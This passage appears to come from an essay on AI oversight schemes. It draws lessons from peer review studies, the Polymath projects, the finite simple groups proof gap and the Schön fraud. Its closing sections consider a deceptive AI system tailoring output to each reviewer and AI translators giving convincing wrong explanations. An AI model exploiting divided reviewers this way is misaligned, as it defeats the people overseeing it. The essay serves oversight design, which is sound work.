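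These findings are correlations, and they measure how much a project produced. A project spread over five universities might produce fewer papers that are just as reliable. Still, the studies suggest that people from different fields can work together fairly well if they talk, and an oversight scheme that isolates its reviewers prevents them from talking.

### Reviewing work that crosses fields

Peer review resembles an oversight scheme more closely. A journal typically sends a paper to a few specialists, who write their reports separately, and an editor combines their judgements. Each reviewer sees the whole paper, so the work is divided by what each can understand.

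*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) measured how much the issues raised by reviewers of the same paper overlap, using a sample of 298 papers. On average, a paper's reviewers raised 27 different issues between them, and 81% of these were each raised by only one reviewer. A single reviewer raised about 20% of a paper's issues, and a committee of three or four raised 57%.

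The study also estimated how many issues further reviewers would have raised, with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If most species turn up in only one trap, many others have probably escaped all of them. In its simple form, the method estimates the number missed as

Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

where Q₁ is the number of issues raised by exactly one reviewer and Q₂ the number raised by exactly two. If one reviewer each raised 22 issues and two reviewers each raised four others, about 60 more would be missing. With a refined version of the formula, the study put the typical total at about 90. On average, one reviewer found about 6% of the estimated total and a committee 18%.

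Not every issue that a reviewer raises is a real fault, so these figures don't mean that reviewers miss 82% of mistakes. The estimate of 90 also covers only issues that reviewers of the same kind would eventually raise, so it leaves out any fault that lies between two fields if no one in the pool knows both.

There is less evidence about papers that combine fields. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) analysed 128,950 accepted and rejected papers submitted to 62 science and engineering journals. It measured separately how much each paper's topic and references mixed fields. A one-standard-deviation increase in the mix of topics went with a 1.2-point lower chance of acceptance, while the same increase in the mix of references went with a 0.9-point higher chance. Papers with very mixed topics did no worse than others if their references were equally mixed,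 and journals that described themselves as interdisciplinary showed no penalty for mixed topics.

These differences are small and don't support the common complaint that journals are generally hostile to such work. But acceptance rates can't show whether reviewers understood the papers, because reviewers who missed every fault in how the papers combined two fields would accept more papers.

Researchers who do interdisciplinary work often say that reviewers do not understand it. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey about software research that draws on other fields, 14 participants described reviewers who lacked the necessary expertise. One said that reviewers from different disciplines sometimes ask for conflicting changes. Vesma (2026) surveyed 164 researchers at a British university and interviewed 12 for *Possibilities for the peer review of interdisciplinary research*. Some reviewers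 had received papers outside their field with little guidance from the editor. Yet authors who rated their experience on a scale from −5 to +5 gave it an average of 1.7.

Some of the reviewers in Vesma's interviews tell the editor which parts of a paper they can't judge. Any oversight scheme could improve with little effort by doing the same, because it would then be clear when every reviewer has declined to judge a part. This wouldn't reveal a connection that none of the reviewers noticed.

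Grant reviewers face a similar problem. Xiang and colleagues cite one study in which proposals that combined fields were less likely to win funding, and another in which this disadvantage was smaller when review panels were not organised by discipline. In 2023 UKRI, the UK's national research funder, launched a scheme that replaced outside specialist reviews with a group of assessors trained to judge how well a proposal's disciplines fitted together. UKRI said that doing without the specialist reviews would prevent "death by 1000 cuts" from people who looked only at their own discipline.

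*Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scheme funded 68 projects and that applicants and assessors valued it. UKRI concludes in the foreword that the trained assessors made more balanced and confident judgements. Those judgements may not be more accurate, however, and it will take years to learn whether these assessors chose better projects than specialists would have.

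None of this evidence directly measures whether panels of specialists miss faults between fields. Researchers could test this by planting faults in papers. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who reviewed it found an average of two. A new version could use papers that combine two fields, with some faults planted within each field and others in the connection between them. If panels found far fewer of the second sort, even when both sorts were equally serious and equally obvious to someone who knew both fields, the division into specialities would be the likely cause.

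### Mathematics in the open

In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on a blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem together in public. He hoped that many people could each contribute small ideas, without anyone having to think especially hard. The project, called Polymath, resembled Ought's factored cognition in relying on small contributions from many people, but everyone in Polymath could read everything.

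The first problem concerned a game like noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Mathematicians already knew that any large enough set of squares must contain a complete line, and Gowers wanted a simpler proof. In 37 days, 27 people found one, writing about 800 comments that contained 170,000 words. By then, a newcomer had to read all of this before joining in. Ought's relay programmers had the same problem with ten-page documents.

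A later project was easier to divide. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 70 million apart. Terence Tao and others then used the Polymath format to lower this bound. Zhang's proof had three stages. The first shows how evenly the primes are spread among certain sequences, which gives a number called ϖ. The second uses ϖ to find a pattern size k for which any allowed pattern of k numbers, moved along the number line, contains at least two primes infinitely often. The third looks for the narrowest allowed pattern of that size, whose width is the bound on the gap. For example, the pattern 0, 2, 6 is allowed, and moving it along by 5 gives the primes 5, 7 and 11. The pattern 0, 2, 4 isn't allowed, because one of its three numbers is always divisible by 3 wherever it is moved.

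| | Zhang's proof | Polymath's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness of the primes (ϖ) | 1/1168 | 7/600 |
| Size of the pattern (k) | 3,500,000 | 632 |
| Guaranteed gap | 70,000,000 | 4,680 |

People working on one stage needed only a single number from the stage before, much like the average temperature in Simon's building. Someone could therefore search for narrow patterns by computer without understanding the deep theory behind ϖ. The boundaries between stages were already clear from Zhang's proof, though, and Tao and several others understood all three stages. James Maynard then found a different method, which the group would not have reached by improving the existing stages. His method brought the gap down to 600 by itself, and a second phase of the project built on it to reach 246.

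### A proof spread over hundreds of papers

Mathematicians proved a much larger theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, without one shared discussion. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem lists them all, and all but 26 belong to a few infinite families.

About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers. Daniel Gorenstein had laid out a plan for it in 1972, dividing the possible groups into cases. Each author or team showed that the groups in one case were already on the list. Others could use that result without reading its proof, as long as the cases together covered every possibility.

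Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the case of quasithin groups was missing. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on it but had neither finished nor published the work. Many specialists believed the case was settled. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap with a proof of more than 1,200 pages, published in 2004. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with a smaller omission.

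A referee who checked any of the published papers perfectly would not have found the gap, because the problem was a missing paper. To find it, someone had to go through a list of the required cases and confirm that each had a finished proof. That takes far less mathematics than checking the proofs, yet the gap took 21 years to fix. In an oversight scheme, a computer could easily check that every planned part has an approval attached, but not whether the plan had left out a case.

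The theorem turned out to be true, and the missing case added no groups to the list. Mathematicians who had relied on it since 1983 were either lucky or had good judgement about which gaps would be filled. Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons also began a shorter and more unified proof, partly because so few people understood all of the first. The new proof had reached ten volumes by 2023.

### What Schön's co-authors could have checked

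Between 1998 and 2002, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön reported a series of spectacular results at Bell Labs, including transistors made from a single layer of molecules. After outsiders found suspicious similarities in his data, Bell Labs asked a committee led by the physicist Malcolm Beasley to investigate. In September 2002, the committee concluded that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of 24 alleged cases. It cleared all his co-authors of misconduct.

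Schön had made nearly all the devices and measurements alone. His co-authors contributed materials, such as crystals, or helped interpret the results. None of them had witnessed the most important measurements. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted almost all the raw data. He also could not produce a working device for the committee to test.

A crystal grower who saw only a finished graph could not have known that Schön had calculated some of its points from an equation. But any co-author could have asked to see the raw data or watch a measurement without knowing much about transistors. The committee wondered whether Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author on many of the papers, should have insisted on more evidence for such extraordinary claims. It found no widely accepted standard for co-authors' responsibilities to one another.

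The physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen noticed the clearest sign of fraud, which was that graphs of different devices in different papers contained the same random noise. Each graph looked fine by itself, so a reviewer with only one paper had no reason to object, but almost anyone who saw the graphs side by side could see the problem. Oversight schemes could include this kind of comparison with little extra effort by having someone search across the parts of a task for repeated data, copied errors and results that agree too well.

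Other laboratories had tried to reproduce Schön's work, often for many months, and failed. These failures should have raised doubts sooner, but many physicists assumed that he had a knack for making the devices. A failed replication is weak evidence against a result if success depends on skills that the paper does not describe.

### Knowledge that is costly to move

In 1994, the economist Eric von Hippel introduced the term "sticky information" for knowledge that is expensive to move. He defined stickiness as the extra cost of getting a piece of information to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use, so it depends on the recipient as well as the information. A ventilation engineer can explain an airflow limit to another engineer in one sentence but might need an afternoon to explain it to a chemist.

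The sociologist Harry Collins had found an extreme case in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to build a new kind of laser. No group he studied succeeded using published papers alone. The successful groups had all been in contact with someone who had already built one, though contact didn't guarantee success.

Von Hippel called information "sticky" when it is hard to move. He argued that people tend to solve a problem where the stickiest information is, because moving the problem is easier than moving the information. If two places each hold sticky information, the work goes back and forth between them. A company may also divide a project so that each part needs sticky information from only one place, or spend money to make the information easier to move.

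Manufacturers of custom computer chips took the last of these options. They knew how to make chips, and their customers knew what the chips had to do. The manufacturers put their production rules into design software instead of sending engineers back and forth. Customers could then design their own chips, and the software rejected any design the factory couldn't make.

The battery factory's engineer could do something similar by giving the staffing manager a small calculator that shows whether the air stays dry enough for a given number of people in the room and a given handover length. The manager could use it to check new rotas, whereas a number such as "eight people" would have helped only with the original one. The calculator would solve the problem of the two choices that depend on each other, provided the engineer realised that the manager needed it.

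### People who can talk to both sides

Collins and Robert Evans studied people who understand a speciality and can talk about it as its members do, but cannot do the work. They call this ability "interactional expertise". A good science journalist or project manager may have some of it.

Collins had spent more than 30 years among physicists who study gravitational waves when he took part in a test of this ability. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine researchers in the field compared the two sets of answers. Seven of the researchers couldn't tell who was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins.

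A person like this could help with the gaps between specialities, such as the one between the battery factory's engineer and its staffing manager. Colfer and Baldwin similarly found that some firms did well partly because they employed people who understood components made elsewhere. UKRI relies on the same idea when it trains assessors, though it does so in training sessions rather than over decades.

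But the test measured whether Collins could answer like a physicist, not whether he could find a mistake in a physicist's work, which is harder and matters more for oversight. Thirty years is also a long time to prepare a reviewer, and someone would have to know in advance which pairs of fields needed one.

AI systems are already good at talking about many fields they don't practise, so they could easily translate between reviewers. They might also suggest connections that specialists would miss. But a system that can explain ventilation convincingly to a chemist can also give a convincing wrong explanation, and the chemist would struggle to notice. It would be safer to have a separate system do the translating and have the ventilation engineer confirm what it told the chemist.

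### Time and trial

Science can tolerate unreliable checks partly because the checking continues. Other researchers try to use a result, and if it is wrong, their own work eventually goes wrong too. Schön's fraud lasted only a few years because many laboratories wanted to build on his results, but a result that nobody uses may never be checked again. Correction can also be slow. The missing case in the classification took two decades to close, and continental drift won general acceptance only in the 1960s, about 50 years after Alfred Wegener proposed it.

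A company that has to decide this month whether to release an AI model can't wait for any of this. For less dangerous decisions, such as approving a library or a data-analysis tool, developers can rely partly on later use to reveal errors, as scientists do.

The boundaries between scientific fields also developed through experience. Biochemistry formed when biologists and chemists kept needing one another's methods. Researchers learned which facts they had to report by seeing what went wrong when someone left them out. These arrangements are far from perfect, but people have tested them on a great many problems. An AI system that splits a new kind of task into parts has no comparable experience with that task, so the success of scientific specialities gives little reason to trust how it divides the task.

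The comparison also makes overseeing AI look easier than it may be, because most scientists aren't trying to deceive their colleagues. Science still had trouble with one physicist who was. A deceptive AI system could produce far more material than Schön did and tailor each part to the person who would review it.

In other respects, developers have more control than scientists. They can record everything an AI agent does and keep the raw data where the agent can't delete it. They can run the agent again from the same starting point, or give the same part to several reviewers without telling them about each other, which few journals could afford to do with every paper. Developers could require from the start most of what Schön's co-authors failed to ask for. Someone would still have to check this material and compare the parts with one another.
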